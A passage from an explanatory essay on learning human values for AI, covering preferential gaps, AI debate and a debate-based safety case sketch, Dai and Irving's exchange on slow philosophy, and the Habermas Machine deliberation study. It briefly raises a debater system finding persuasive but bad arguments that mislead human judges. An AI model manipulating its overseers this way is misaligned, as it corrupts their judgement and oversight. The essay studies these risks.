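But her weight may be no more definite than "somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6", in which case she has no preference between the two countries. A debate that dwells on hunger might leave her at 0.35, and one that dwells on political prisoners might leave her at 0.55. She could feel equally sure each time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this lack of preference a preferential gap and cite experiments that found such gaps in people. A gap differs from a tie because someone who valued both options exactly equally would choose whichever came with an extra £10, while someone with a gap might still have no preference.

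Debate may therefore be more trustworthy when it helps people evaluate the options than when it pushes them to weigh one value against another. A method for learning values should also allow a person to have no preference. Irving and Askell's version of debate permits ties, but a judge who has just heard two persuasive cases may not notice that she should declare a tie.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a role for reflection. They suggest modelling people's mistakes as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly, so that a machine could give more weight to decisions someone had thought about for longer. They think this model might also avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, because it rules out perverse planners for a better reason than simplicity. The machine would still need to know whose arguments the person had been thinking about.

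Their larger proposal is that AI systems should follow standards that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A judge would then decide which answer a good medical assistant would give, instead of which answer she prefers. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, which draws on their argument, the comparisons that raters make to help train language models are already better understood as judgments of this kind. An agreed standard would give judges something to check a verdict against, but people first have to agree on it, and it will not cover every case.

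### Philosophy takes time

Even if values are settled, finding them may take too long. Wei Dai makes this argument in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), which describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. Philosophy may work on any kind of problem, but very slowly, and some questions have remained open for thousands of years. A proof can end a dispute in mathematics, but in philosophy someone can always reply, and possibly no fixed number of rounds of debate would be enough. Dai compares this to a computer that may revise its answer at any time. Even if it eventually settles on the right answer, nobody watching can tell whether it has done so yet.

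In 2025 he raised the problem in a discussion of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which relies on people usually giving good answers. A debater might ask a judge something she had never considered, and she would give a confused answer or need a lot of time. The sketch allows for occasional mistakes, but nobody can count them when the questions have no known answers.

Irving replied that researchers could turn part of a difficult subject into precise rules, check the rules against people's ordinary judgements, and then rely less on people. Dai doubted that anyone could quickly become confident in such rules. He pointed to decision theory, the study of rational choice, where proposals that looked right have turned out to be flawed. Irving answered that a flawed theory can still be useful, as Newtonian physics is. Dai objected that people can't say exactly where their philosophical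 theories hold. He also worried that people who accept a bad philosophical argument are hard to talk out of it, so a system searching for persuasive arguments could do lasting damage.

Irving hopes that debaters could at least show when a question lies outside the range where a theory has proved reliable. The AI system would then decline to answer. This would make it less useful than a system with a better theory, and Irving accepts that the plan fails if people need perfect answers, for example because rival AI systems are competing. He thinks Dai's worries are less likely to be decisive than Dai does, but he doesn't dismiss them.

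Irving's plan depends on recognising the limits of a theory, which is harder for values than for physics. Physicists know the speeds and distances at which they have tested Newton's laws. With values, the warning signs would include verdicts that change with the order of the arguments or the skill of the debaters, but a shared bias might leave no such sign.

AI might speed up philosophy. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* argues that AI systems could become good at philosophy because it depends mostly on thinking and needs few experiments. But many new arguments would not help people much unless they could tell which to accept. In the Forethought interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether AI systems will inevitably be worse at philosophy than at coding, mathematics and science, where developers can check many answers automatically and training is therefore much easier.

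### Deliberating with other people

If some moral questions have no correct answer, people may have to work out together what they want. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator for this purpose, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the draft that does best under a voting rule, then revises it in response to their criticism.

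Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also tended to move closer together. The most successful statements included minority criticisms while respecting the majority's position.

A debater succeeds by defeating an opponent, whereas this mediator succeeds when people endorse its statement. But they might endorse it because it is vague or because they have stopped arguing. The mediator also decides how to word the options, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets show how much the form of a question can affect the answer. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, group discussion raised people's confidence but not their accuracy, which the researchers could see only because they had an answer key.

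Researchers could still test how far a group's agreement depends on the mediator. They could give the same written opinions to several differently trained mediators and assign similar groups to each. If the groups endorsed incompatible statements, the result would depend on the mediator as well as on the members' values. If they endorsed much the same statement, the agreement would be harder to attribute to any one mediator's wording.
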